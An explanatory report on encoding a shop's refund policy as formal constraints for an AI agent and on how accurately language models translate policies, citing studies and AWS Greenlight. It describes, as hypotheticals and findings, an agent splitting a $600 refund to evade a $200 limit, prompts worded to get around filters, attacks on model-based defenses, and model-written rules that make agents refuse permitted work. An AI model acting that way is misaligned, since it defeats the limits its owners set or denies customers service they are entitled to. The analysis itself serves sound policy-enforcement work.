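Cedar allows such proofs partly because it omits some features. It has no loops or recursion, and it cannot take earlier requests into account, as the split refund showed. It also returns only "allow" or "deny". To express "ask a manager", the shop has to define asking as a separate action that the agent may take, or set up the gateway to turn certain refusals into questions.

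Datalog can follow a chain of records of any length. Suppose the shop replaces faulty items, and the 90 days run from delivery of the original item however many replacements followed. Three rules express this:

```
TracesTo(i, i) :- Bought(i).
TracesTo(i, o) :- ReplacementFor(i, j), TracesTo(j, o).
Deny(r) :- RefundOf(r, i), TracesTo(i, o), Late(o), not ShopFault(r).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule traces a purchased item to itself. The second traces a replacement to the same original purchase as the item it replaced, so it works for any number of replacements. The last rule blocks a refund if the original item is past the limit and the shop was not at fault. In Cedar, another program would have to follow the chain of replacements and supply the original delivery date as a field.

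Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog for their monitor because agents' actions form such chains. An email may depend on a summary, which depends on a document that an attacker wrote. They also point out that evaluation always ends with a single result, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of recorded facts. This matters when an action has to wait for the result. But no program can decide for every pair of recursive Datalog policies whether one allows more than the other. The researchers also let rules call outside functions, including classifiers. A rule could use a classifier to score how much a claim looks like fraud, but proofs about the rules wouldn't show that the score is right.

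Temporal logic describes the order of events. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check plans written by GPT-4, such as a schedule for cooking several dishes at once. The system translates a rule like "mix the ingredients before cooking the meatballs" into a formula, and a program called a model checker compares each step of the plan with that formula.

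The operators don't always mean what the English words do. In VeriPlan's logic, "A until B" also requires B to happen eventually. If the shop writes "no refund until a manager approves" this way, the formula is violated when the manager turns the customer down and the shop pays no refund. The shop has to add "or no refund ever". Plain temporal logic also lacks durations. VeriPlan's example formula for scheduling a three-hour writing block includes the block and the days, but not the three hours.

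Temporal logic can also express duties, such as "every complaint eventually gets an answer". A model checker can test this on a complete plan, but a checkpoint that monitors events as they happen can never find a violation, because the answer might still come. The shop would have to add a deadline to make the duty enforceable.

General code, such as a Python program, can express anything a computer can work out from the data. The speeding experiment used programs of this kind. But Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever pays out more than $200. Programmers can still prove this about a particular program, but each new program may need a new proof.

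| Language | Can express | Cannot express | What a checker can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission graph in the Policy Machine | Which kinds of user may act on which kinds of resource | Conditions, amounts | Which permissions each user has |
| Cedar | Conditions and exceptions on the fields of one request | Earlier requests, unless a field summarizes them | Whether one policy allows anything that another does not |
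| Datalog | Chains of records, approvals, past events | Matters of degree, unless an outside function scores them | A single verdict for each request, but no general comparison of policies |
| Linear temporal logic | The order of events, duties to act | Durations, running totals | Whether a plan, or a model of a system, satisfies the rule |
| General code | Anything computable from the data | Anything missing from the data | Whatever somebody can prove about that program |

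A more expressive language can't make up for a missing field. If nobody records whose fault a late parcel was, a Python program has the same minimum of 30 errors as a Cedar policy. But adding a field can often make a richer language unnecessary. To stop split refunds, the shop's order system can keep a running total of refunds on each order and send it with every request. Plain Cedar can then compare the total with $200. The shop keeps the simpler language and its guarantees, but now depends on the order system to keep the total accurate.

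### Hard and soft constraints

The requirements also differ in strength. The shop never wants to refund more than the customer paid, but it only wants its agent to lean toward generosity. Computer scientists distinguish hard constraints, which a solution must satisfy, from soft constraints, which it should satisfy if possible.

VeriPlan let users set the strictness of each rule with a slider from 0 to 100%. A lower setting made the system less likely to include the rule when it checked a plan, but users might naturally think it let the plan depart further from the rule. Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, and four said the effect of the percentages was unclear. In one scenario, the user had to escort members of a family through a hospital one at a time. One participant set the rule against anyone walking without an escort to 70% and explained this as a way to negotiate, although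 the scenario presented the rule as a hospital safety protocol.

The successor system, *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the slider with two labels, hard and soft, which users assign to each rule. A model checker tests the plan against the hard rules. A language model rates the plan on the soft rules from one to five stars, with an explanation. Twelve people planned a trip, a wedding or a dinner with four versions of the system, which offered both kinds of rule, only hard rules, only soft rules, or neither.

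Participants found the version with both hard and soft rules more useful and satisfying than the one with only hard rules. Each hard check took about three minutes, which discouraged them from revising their plans. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the version with both and the one with only soft rules, but they made fewer corrections with both. Six participants were especially frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, because they had assumed it would enforce hard rules strictly. Soft ratings also had problems, as one participant got a five-star plan that broke some of the hard rules.

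In another study, six professionals, including an accountant and a construction superintendent, used the system for their own planning tasks. They mostly used hard rules, for constraints such as budgets and deadlines, and often left the soft rules blank. Both groups were small, and the system ran on GPT-4, which is now old. A current model would probably judge soft rules better, but the professionals preferred hard rules because of the work they do, so that preference may not change.

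Soft constraints suit planning because the system can compare several plans and choose the best. The refund gateway receives one request at a time and must either approve or reject it, so it can't apply a soft rule such as generosity. But the agent can apply a soft rule earlier, when it chooses what to propose. If the hard rules allow a refund, a replacement or store credit, an agent told to be generous can let a long-standing customer choose.

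### Leaving a clause to judgment

If the shop decides not to encode a clause, it can leave the clause in the agent's prompt or send the relevant cases to a manager.

Sending a request to a manager is worthwhile when the review costs less than the errors it prevents. Refunding all 100 late requests cost $5,600 in errors, so if managers always decide correctly, reviewing every request is cheaper as long as each review costs less than $56. A fault field that is right 90% of the time leaves managers less to correct. Paying the 34 requests it marks as the shop's fault costs $560 in errors, or about $16 each, and refusing the other 66 costs $750, or about $11 each. A $14 review is therefore worthwhile only for the first group. Real managers also make mistakes, especially if they approve requests all day. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human weakness as a factor in two of the eleven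 attacks on AI agents it analyzes.

Leaving the clause to the model takes much less effort than asking a manager, and OpenAI has made a general case for relying more on models' judgment. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also drops much of the detailed style guidance and explains how models should use context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people want.

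The Spec warns, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases that nobody fully anticipated. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's. In the shop, a literal agent might split a $600 refund into three payments because each is within the limit. An agent that guesses at the owner's wishes might pay the whole $600 because it concluded that the owner would want to keep this customer. The new Spec tells models not to get around restrictions by indirect means, which would cover the split payments.

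Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has kept the Spec's red lines, which are fixed limits, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework", but it is prose guidance for models, so a program can't use it to block a payment.

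The main argument for fixed rules is still that a program outside the model can enforce them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that persistent attackers have repeatedly bypassed defenses that depend on a model's own behavior, but concedes that fixed rules suit agents less well than ordinary software. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs in advance because the app does a known set of jobs, whereas an agent gets its tasks in conversation, and they can change partway through.

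A model's past error rate is a less reliable guide to its future errors when someone can gain by causing a mistake. On past requests, a model that judged fault correctly 90% of the time might make the same ten errors as the fault field, at the same cost of $1,310. But customers can't easily influence the field if it comes from the courier's tracking records, while a customer who finds a story that convinces the model can use it again or post it online. The model's error rate on past requests would then understate its error rate on future ones. This matters much less for a clause like "be friendly", where nobody profits from an error.

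Fraud is the hardest clause to place, because it needs judgment and also attracts people who want to deceive whoever judges. The shop can use fixed rules to limit the damage and leave the judgment within them. If the agent can never pay more than $200 per order, one successful lie costs at most $200, though many lies could still add up. A reasonable division of the six requirements looks like this:

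| Requirement | Where to put it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Up to $200 per order without asking | Constraint | Total already refunded on the order |
| 2. Ask a manager about more | Constraint that sends the case to a manager | A way to ask as well as allow or refuse |
| 3. Refuse after 90 days, unless the shop, courier or manufacturer was at fault | Constraint with an exception | Delivery date and a fault field |
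| 4. Late requests from customers of three years or more | Constraint that sends the case to a manager | Date of the customer's first order |
| 5. Claims that look like fraud | Constraint for the two listed signs; the agent's judgment for the rest, with a manager deciding | A receipt check and a count of lost-parcel claims per address |
| 6. Original means of payment, never more than the customer paid | Constraint | Payment record |

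A customer of six years who asks on day 95 meets the conditions of both requirement 3 and requirement 4, so the constraint for requirement 3 needs a second exception. Without it, the refusal will override the instruction to ask a manager. The fault field should come from the shop's or the courier's records, because if the agent supplied the value, requirement 3 would depend on the model again.

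## How language models carry out the translation, and how accurately

The shop now has six settled requirements and a place for each, but someone still has to write the constraints. A language model can write them in seconds, and they nearly always look right, but their accuracy depends on how much of the writing the model does itself, how long the source text is, and what researchers count as an error.

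### One refund rule, written directly and through a template

The simplest method is to ask the model for the finished constraint. The prompt contains the requirement, a description of the constraint language, and a list of the fields the gateway can read. AWS's checkpoint for agents works in roughly this way. According to AWS's documentation, the service also validates each candidate Cedar policy against the tool schema, which lists the agent's tools and their inputs.

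Requirement 3 refuses refunds more than 90 days after delivery, unless the shop, its courier or the manufacturer was at fault. Asked for a Cedar rule, a model might write:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when   { context.days_since_delivery > 90 }
unless { ["shop", "courier", "manufacturer"].contains(context.fault) };
```

This is correct, apart from the second exception that requirement 4 calls for. But a version that counted from the order date or left out the last line would also be well-formed Cedar and load just as easily.

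A template divides the work. The model fills in a form, called an intermediate representation, and a compiler then converts the form into the constraint. The compiler is an ordinary program with fixed rules and contains no language model. For the shop, the completed form might look like this:

```
source:     requirement 3
actor:      agent
strength:   must not
action:     refund
condition:  days_since_delivery > 90
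exception:  fault is one of shop, courier, manufacturer
```

The compiler turns "must not" into `forbid`, puts the condition after `when` and the exception after `unless`, and produces the same three lines of Cedar. As long as the model uses the exception field, the compiler attaches the exception to the rule it limits, so the exception can't become a separate permission that the prohibition overrides. If the model leaves the field empty for a sentence containing "unless", a reviewer can easily spot the gap and use the source line to find the requirement to reread.

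The model still has to interpret the sentence correctly. If it wrongly enters `days_since_order` as the condition, the compiler will turn the mistake into valid Cedar. The form also has no field for anything its designers didn't think of. For example, Requirement 5 leaves some signs of fraud to the judgment of whoever handles the claim, and the form has nowhere to record that.

Designers can also restrict the model's output to a grammar, with or without a template. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. A separate program can exclude all tokens that would break the required format, leaving the model to choose among the rest. After "strength", for example, the model could write "may" or "must not" but not "probably". If the grammar lists the fields the gateway records, the model can't invent a new one.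 It can still pick `days_since_order`, because that is a real field.

### What the template and the grammar each contribute

Researchers at the Beeck Center tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on SNAP and Medicaid rules between June 2024 and February 2025. When they asked the model to find the rules in policy documents by itself, its answers changed with the wording of the prompt. They therefore compiled a template by hand, listing rules such as the income limit for each family size, and had the model fill in the values for six states.

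Without the policy documents, GPT-4o got none of the income and asset limits right. It got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, but these differ less between states. The 0% score on limits mainly measures the model's memory, because without the documents it could only recall or guess each state's limits. Giving it the documents largely fixed these errors.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write eligibility software. In one design, the model summarized a policy excerpt, turned its summary into an outline of the logic, and turned the outline into code. The code didn't run. A single detailed prompt worked better, although its output was only partly correct. Current models write much better code, so these results are out of date. Even with a newer model, though, each step of the first design could add errors to those before it, because every step relies on a language model, which,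 unlike a compiler, can misread its input.

Habib and colleagues tested templates and grammars on Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model that anyone can download. They ran it on one server with two consumer graphics cards. For each of their 714 sentences, the model received the sentence, the two sentences before it and six worked examples, then filled in a template with who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. The researchers had designed the template using 20 of the 714 sentences, adding features when a sentence didn't fit. Excluding those 20 left the exact-match score unchanged.

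Without a grammar, the compiler couldn't convert 32 of the 714 outputs (4.5%), usually because a part was missing or of the wrong kind. With the grammar, it could convert every output. The exact-match score, which is the share of sentences whose output equals the human annotator's rules, barely changed, from 44.1% without the grammar to 44.5% with it. That difference is about three sentences, no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

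The template made more difference. Habib and colleagues compared their system with direct extraction, in which the same model wrote the permission graph's rules without a template. They also compared it with Text2NGAC, their own earlier system, which combined several commercial models, and with Code4Policy, another team's method. They judged whether each output had the same meaning as its sentence.

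| Method | Faithful to the sentence | Correct with no problem at all | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template and grammar | 95.7% | 77.0% | 44.5% |
| Direct, with the kind of rule supplied | 90.3% | 71.3% | 44.7% |
| Text2NGAC | 90.2% | 73.0% | Not compared |
| Direct, with the kind of rule predicted by the model | 89.5% | 69.6% | 40.9% |
| Code4Policy | 83.9% | 51.7% | 1.5% |

The "kind of rule" is whether a sentence states a permission, a prohibition, a duty or membership of a category. Direct extraction needs this information first. It was given the correct kind, which it wouldn't have in practice, and still made more than twice as many errors as the template.

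Code4Policy also uses a template, but it did worse than using none. Its template has fields for permissions and denials but not for duties or categories, so the method failed on every sentence that needed either. A template helps only if it has fields for what the text contains, so someone has to check this before using it on a new kind of document.

Habib and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the template and none to the grammar, because the template without the grammar still beat direct extraction on exact match, by 44.1% to 40.9%. But they report no faithfulness score for that version. If the 32 outputs that failed to compile counted as unfaithful, the grammar could account for up to 4.5 points of the 6.2-point lead over direct extraction with a predicted kind of rule. The template probably produced most of the improvement in reading sentences, but its share is less certain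 than they suggest.

With a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, the template and grammar raised faithfulness from 80.1% to 91.7%, almost twice the gain with Qwen. Stronger models might therefore gain less. However, Text2NGAC used commercial models, which cost $11 to $47 per 1,000 sentences, and was less faithful than a single modest model with a template and grammar.

### Why the same outputs score 44.5% and 95.7%

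Exact match measures agreement with one annotator's way of writing rules. If the annotator calls a resource `appointment_detail` and the model writes `appointment_details`, the output fails. It also fails if the annotator encodes "the system displays the list" as a statement about what the system contains but the model encodes it as a duty to display the list. When a second person annotated the same sentences, the two annotators didn't always agree even on the kind of rule. The text comparison of the Australian copyright coders' work had the same weakness.

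The two measures can differ widely, as they did on the 54 sentences about conference management. Direct extraction, when given the kind of rule, matched the annotator on 74.1% of the sentences and was faithful on 79.6%. The template matched the annotator on only 29.6% but was faithful on all 54. The examples in the direct method's prompt followed the annotator's conventions, and the model copied those conventions even when it misread the sentence.

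Exact-match scoring can even count a mistake as correct. One sentence lets patients view their upcoming appointments, but the annotator recorded the resource as "appointment", which includes past ones. An output that also says "appointment" gets full marks although it grants too much access. Habib and colleagues found 18 such cases among the 714 sentences.

They therefore compared each output with its sentence and marked it as correct, slightly flawed, or wrong. An output that left out the sentence's main point was marked wrong, so the score partly measures coverage as well as faithfulness. The 95.7% includes both correct and slightly flawed outputs.

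That makes the figure generous for access control, because a name that is too general counts as a minor problem. If a rule uses "patient record" where the sentence has "patient identifier", its main permission may be right, but a program that enforces it will reveal the whole record. Some of the 133 outputs with minor problems were harmless, but the 77.0% with no problem is the more relevant figure for anyone planning to enforce the rules without reviewing them.

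The researchers marked the outputs themselves, with a language model's help, in a single pass. They shuffled the outputs and hid which system had produced each one. This guards against favoring one system, but a lenient marking guide would still raise all the scores. The sentences were also fairly easy to translate, because earlier researchers had already picked them out of the requirements documents as statements of policy. The system didn't have to find the rules in a long document or notice that an exception on page 40 limited a permission on page 3.

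### Whole documents

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, gave their system that harder job, using parts of the EU's AI Act, the US health-privacy rule HIPAA, NIST's voluntary AI risk framework, and Microsoft's responsible AI standard.

Their program first splits a document into paragraphs. The researchers settled on paragraphs because single sentences produced incomplete rules when a qualification was in a neighboring sentence, and overlapping groups of sentences produced duplicates. The program can then select only paragraphs with words such as "must" or "unless", which saves money but misses obligations phrased in other ways. A language model fills in a template for each rule, with fields for the actor, the kind of data, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that would show compliance. The program calls a model a second time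 to look for gaps and contradictions, and a third time to make small repairs. Finally, the program merges duplicates and a model marks which rules have an objective test.

In this template, unlike Habib and colleagues', the conditions, exceptions and requirements are still ordinary sentences, each in its own labeled field. Someone has to translate them again before a gateway can apply them, so the template is not executable as written, despite the paper's title.

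To measure quality, two people independently extracted rules from sample passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Coverage is the share of rule-containing passages for which the system produced at least one rule. Field similarity measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the contents of the fields match the human version. A language model did most of the similarity scoring.

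| Document | Passages with rules | Coverage | Field similarity | Rules with an objective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 55% | 0.24 | 33% |
| NIST framework | 33 | 71% | 0.26 | 44% |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 76% | 0.26 | 86% |
| Microsoft standard | 71 | 75% | 0.30 | 75% |

Datla and colleagues write that the extracted rules closely match strong human baselines. Their claim is fair for finding the right passages but hard to reconcile with similarity scores of 0.24 to 0.30. Even the coverage figures are generous, because a passage with three rules counts as covered when the system finds only one of them and badly misstates it.

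Missed passages explain only part of the low similarity. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini covered 94% of passages after checking and repair, but its field similarity was only 0.39. The human version is also an imperfect standard, because the two annotators sometimes disagreed. They agreed well on whether a passage contained a rule (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less on whom the rules applied to (0.63). As with exact match, some of the measured difference must be legitimate variation. Nobody marked these outputs against the source text as Habib and colleagues did, so the true error rate is unknown.

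The researchers also turned three of the HIPAA rules into filters on an assistant's answers. Across 60 prompts, many of them worded to get around the rules, violations fell from 34% to 5%. A language model judged each answer against the extracted rule, not against HIPAA itself, so the filter could have scored just as well if the extraction had misstated the law. The experiment supports enforcing rules outside the model, but it doesn't show that the rules were translated correctly.

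The whole run cost about $20, and each document took between half an hour and three hours. Experienced annotators need five to eight minutes per rule, or roughly 12 to 19 hours for the 140 rules from Microsoft's standard. A model's draft could therefore save a lot of work even if people had to correct much of it, though Datla and colleagues didn't measure how long the corrections would take.

### Why a survey reports much higher error rates

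Habib and colleagues' finding that 4.3% of outputs were unfaithful seems to conflict with a survey from the same year. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing limits for AI agents. It found none that reported a rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended domains, where the translator can't know in advance what kinds of objects and actions will come up.

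The Planetarium benchmark tests how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for stating the objects, the starting situation and the goal. GPT-4o wrote well-formed PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with extra training on the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

Much of the gap between 34.2% and 95.7% comes from the size of what each test counts as one translation. Planetarium compares an entire problem with the reference, so one wrong object or relation spoils it. Habib and colleagues score one sentence at a time. Suppose each sentence has a 95.7% chance of a faithful translation and errors are independent. Then the chance that a policy of *n* sentences contains no error is:

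```
P(no error) = 0.957^n        n = 6: 77%      n = 20: 42%      n = 50: 11%
```

Real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so a completely faithful policy would be somewhat more likely than this. But a translator with a low error rate per sentence will still usually make a mistake somewhere in a long policy.

The standard of correctness also differs. Planetarium's checker accepts different wording but not minor problems, whereas 18.6% of the outputs in the sentence experiment had a minor problem. If these count as errors, the error rate for sentences rises from below 10% to 23%. The sentence experiment also used a narrower domain, a template designed for it, and a newer model than GPT-4o.

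The survey's finding is also limited, because it describes what studies had reported rather than what models can do. Dantas and colleagues finished their main search in May 2026, and when they repeated it in September to check their selection, they found ten earlier studies that the first search had missed. They rate the certainty of the Planetarium figures as "very low" because they come from a single benchmark in a narrow domain. Today's best models would very likely do better. Across different tests, though, well-formed output has consistently been much easier to get than correct output, and a grammar can now guarantee that output is well-formed.

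The sentence experiment is in some ways closer to the shop's case, because the manager has already split the instruction into six short requirements. But Habib and colleagues' template doesn't include quantities, so their score doesn't cover two of the most important conditions, the $200 and the 90 days. The shop would need a template with amounts and dates, and its own test of how well a model fills it in.

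### AWS Greenlight

Companies are already selling this kind of translation. AWS introduced a preview of Greenlight on December 1, 2026. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight as a way to turn a company's guidelines for its agents into rules and then prove that the agents can't break them.

Greenlight's language model drafts policies from materials that a team selects, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). These can include business data, written procedures, security standards and logs of the agent's past tool calls, so the model doesn't need a finished list of requirements. For the shop, the materials might be the refund instruction, the staff handbook and last month's refunds.

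As with the shop's past refund decisions, a pattern in the logs isn't necessarily a rule the company wants. If the agent has been splitting large refunds into small ones, a rule based on its behavior might allow that. The team also leaves more for the model to decide than the manager, who answered questions about the refund instruction. Handbooks and logs can disagree, and the model may have to choose between them.

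After the model drafts the rules, Greenlight uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof, to look for conflicts between rules and for ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. It also looks for gaps and for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could send the records to an outsider, even though each permission seems harmless on its own.

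The company's staff choose which tools and network destinations the agent can reach, and Greenlight blocks all others by default. Before accepting a change to the rules, staff can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. After deployment, Greenlight can propose further changes based on the agent's recent activity, and staff must approve those too.

A proof covers only the rule as written. This limits AWS's claim, reported by Wheatley, that companies will need to test each rule only once because a proof covers every situation. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one. He also praises AWS's documentation for openly stating what the proofs assume. For instance, a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling, and Greenlight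 can't determine who counts as a manager unless the rules or the tool call supply that information.

None of the launch reports gives a figure for how often the model's drafts match the source materials. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for an older service, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares chatbot answers with formal rules built from uploaded documents. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), that figure measures how well the service detects correct answers once the rules exist, not how accurately it translates the documents. For difficult source texts, AWS suggests in *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* having an advanced model rewrite the text as clear logical rules before uploading it. It tells users to always compare the rewrite with the original, since a later comparison with the rewritten text can't reveal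 a clause lost in the rewrite.

Greenlight's preview of blocked calls gives reviewers concrete cases to judge, as the separating requests did for the shop's manager. It is better suited to finding calls that a rule wrongly blocks than calls it wrongly allows. A manager who sees that a new rule would have blocked a refund for a broken item can object at once. A refund that the rule wrongly allows would not appear in the preview, so the manager also needs to check some of the calls that would go through.

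## Why language models distort constraints

Habib and colleagues' best system mistranslated 31 of 714 sentences. More than half of these translations left out the fact that somebody may or must do something. The table sorts the 31 errors and illustrates each type with the shop's refund rules.

| Error | Sentences | The same error in the refund rules | Decision it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission or duty became a containment | 18 | "Pass suspicious claims to a manager" becomes "suspicious claims are a type of claim" | The agent pays $150 on an altered receipt |
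| A duty got the wrong trigger | 7 | The agent tells the manager when it has paid a suspicious claim | The manager hears about the altered receipt after the money has gone |
| A condition disappeared | 4 | The $200 limit no longer counts earlier refunds on the order | The agent pays a second $150 on one order without asking |
| The rule named the wrong object | 1 | The money goes to the card now on the account, not the one used for the purchase | A thief who adds a card to a stolen account gets the refund |
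| The source sentence was empty | 1 | None | None |

A containment places one thing inside another, such as a list inside a system, but doesn't give anyone permission to do anything. In one sentence from a health-record system, a health worker "is presented with" a list of conflicting appointments. The researchers read this as permission to see the list, so they marked an output that only placed the list in the system as an error. At least ten of the 18 containment errors involve phrases like this. A grader who read such sentences as descriptions of a screen would have counted about 21 errors instead of 31.

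The shop's agent has too much freedom if the translation loses a duty, and too little if it loses a permission. If a model translated "the agent may refund up to $200" as a statement that small refunds are routine, a gateway that blocks any action not allowed by a rule would block every refund.

Models also add rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports an audit of a 48-item checklist that GPT 5.4 wrote from an airline's customer-service policy. Two items had no basis in the policy. One required a check that the reservation belonged to the customer, and the other turned a description of when refunds arrive into a duty to inform the customer before acting. The checklist also left out half of a rule about refunds for downgrades. Most of the checklist's errors would make an agent refuse too much.

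Other errors appear only when a rule is checked against the tools it governs. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a small open model extract rules from an airline policy and a retail policy. Of the candidate rules, 29 of 79 for the airline and 7 of 53 for retail named real tools but could not work as written. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating. Staff would quickly notice if an agent couldn't look up any customer, but they could easily miss one that pays on altered receipts. A much larger model still produced six rules out of 91 that relied on an input their tool doesn't have.

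### Choosing one reading without saying so

A model that has to produce a constraint will often produce one even if the text supports several. Hall and Eiers (2026) measured this directly in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They took 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people with kidney failure, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each one into a logical formula five times, at a setting that lets the output vary. All the formulas used the same list of 85 variables, such as pressures and alarm states. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to compare every pair of formulas for the same requirement and find any machine state that one formula allowed and the other ruled out.

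For 12 of the 64 requirements (19%), the solver found a state on which the formulas from different attempts disagreed. The average over all 64 was 1.59 different formulas per requirement, so those 12 had about four different formulas each from five attempts. Two of the requirements set limits for detecting air at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the formulas disagreed about a flow of exactly 200. Someone who ran the translation only once would not have seen that another run might give a different formula.

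The shop's rules still contain a gap of this kind after the manager's answers. Requirement 5 sends a third lost-parcel claim from one address "in a month" to a manager. When claims arrive on January 20, January 28 and February 5, the third goes to a manager if "a month" means the last 30 days, but not if it means a calendar month.

Hall and Eiers next gave the model the disputed states and had it rewrite the 12 requirements until all five formulas for each agreed. This worked for all 12. The agreement shows that the text had become clearer, but because the model chose the new wording, that wording may not match what the machine's designers wanted. The system therefore shows the final wording to a person. The 52 requirements whose formulas never varied may also be mistranslated, because a model can choose the same wrong reading five times.

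Models make similar choices when they apply a policy directly. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies 17 points in two customer-service policies where a competent employee could defend more than one action. The airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows the customer to upgrade the ticket, and it doesn't say whether the customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents tried this and others refused. GPT-5 gave the expected answer to one such task in two of four trials. The test's maintainers were also inconsistent. When they revised the test, they made the two-step route right in one task and wrong in another, and left the clause unchanged.

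### Filling gaps with what is usual

Hall and Eiers assert that a model resolves ambiguity by choosing the reading most common in its training data. Their experiment didn't test this, so it remains an inference. It is plausible because training rewards a model for predicting likely text, and the kinds of mistakes that models make support it.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a model translated "as soon as possible" in an industrial requirement as the temporal operator for "eventually", which a response a year later would satisfy. The operator is common in formal specifications, and the requirement gave no deadline to use instead. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models added assumptions with no basis in the source, including obligations that survive the end of an agreement. Many contracts contain such obligations, so the models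 may have supplied a familiar clause.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine model-written formalizations of ten provisions of EU law and found that they gave different results in some cases. Some of these differences matched disputes among legal commentators. The models received only the text of each provision, whereas a lawyer would also have looked up definitions and settled interpretations. For anything else, the models had to rely on their training, which covers recent and specialized law poorly.

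The shop is most at risk where its customs are unusual. Many return policies count from the date of purchase, so a model might supply that date if the instruction gave only "90 days". Researchers could test this explanation by inventing shops with common and uncommon customs, leaving the same details out of their instructions, and checking whether the model's errors tend to match the common custom.

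### Losing what another clause adds

In four of the 31 errors in Habib and colleagues' study, the translation dropped a condition. Another error came from the list item "a descriptive name for the instructions", which the text permitted only in an earlier sentence. These losses are measured, but their explanation is partly inferred, because a translation can lose a distant clause in two ways.

A model may leave out part of a constraint because it never received the relevant clause. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system that translated Texas statutes one rule at a time. A rule in one section can suspend a duty in another or add a condition to it, and a model that sees only the duty can't include either. A better model would not fix this, because the fault is in how people divided the work.

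The model may also lose track of the rules even when it receives everything. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models handled simple combinations of rules well but did poorly on chains of exceptions three levels deep. Those models were deciding cases, not translating rules, so the result only suggests that translation has the same weakness. The refund rules contain a short chain of exceptions. The agent refuses late requests unless the shop was at fault, and even then it sends suspicious claims to a manager. If the translation omits that last step and a customer asks for a refund on a broken item on day 100 with an altered receipt, the agent will pay the refund instead of sending the claim to a manager.

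A correct rule can also have the wrong effect when it is combined with other rules. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues studied this in computer networks, where a router goes through an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), they built the rules for three routers in a small invented network. GPT-4 wrote each new rule correctly on the first attempt from a plain English request. The user still had to answer 17 questions about where the rules belonged, because the requests did not contain enough information to place them.

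A separate program generated these questions by comparing two versions of the list, one with the new rule at the top and one with it at the bottom. It found a route that the two versions treated differently, showed the user both results, and asked which one they wanted. The prototype could only place the rule at the top or bottom. In a fuller version, each answer would eliminate half of the possible positions, so seven questions would be enough for a list with 100 overlapping rules.

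The researchers examined 237 access lists at a large cloud provider and found that 69 contained overlapping rules with opposite results. 48 of them had more than 20 overlaps. Cedar has no rule order, but the shop still has to decide which rule prevails when two match, and the English sentence for a new rule rarely settles that.

A model could ask such questions itself if it recognized when to ask, but older models did not. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, asked models released between 2023 and early 2025 whether programming requirements were ambiguous. About half of the requirements they flagged were clear. Claude 3.5 missed very few ambiguous requirements, but only because it flagged nearly everything. A manager who gets a question about every sentence will soon stop reading the questions.

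Current models do much better when their instructions tell them to clarify first. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models questioned a simulated client about an incomplete software order and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test in 67 of 100 tasks. The simulated client answered from a complete list of requirements, whereas a shop manager may have to decide when asked. The task also involved building software rather than translating a policy.

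### Wording the prompt, and errors that look valid

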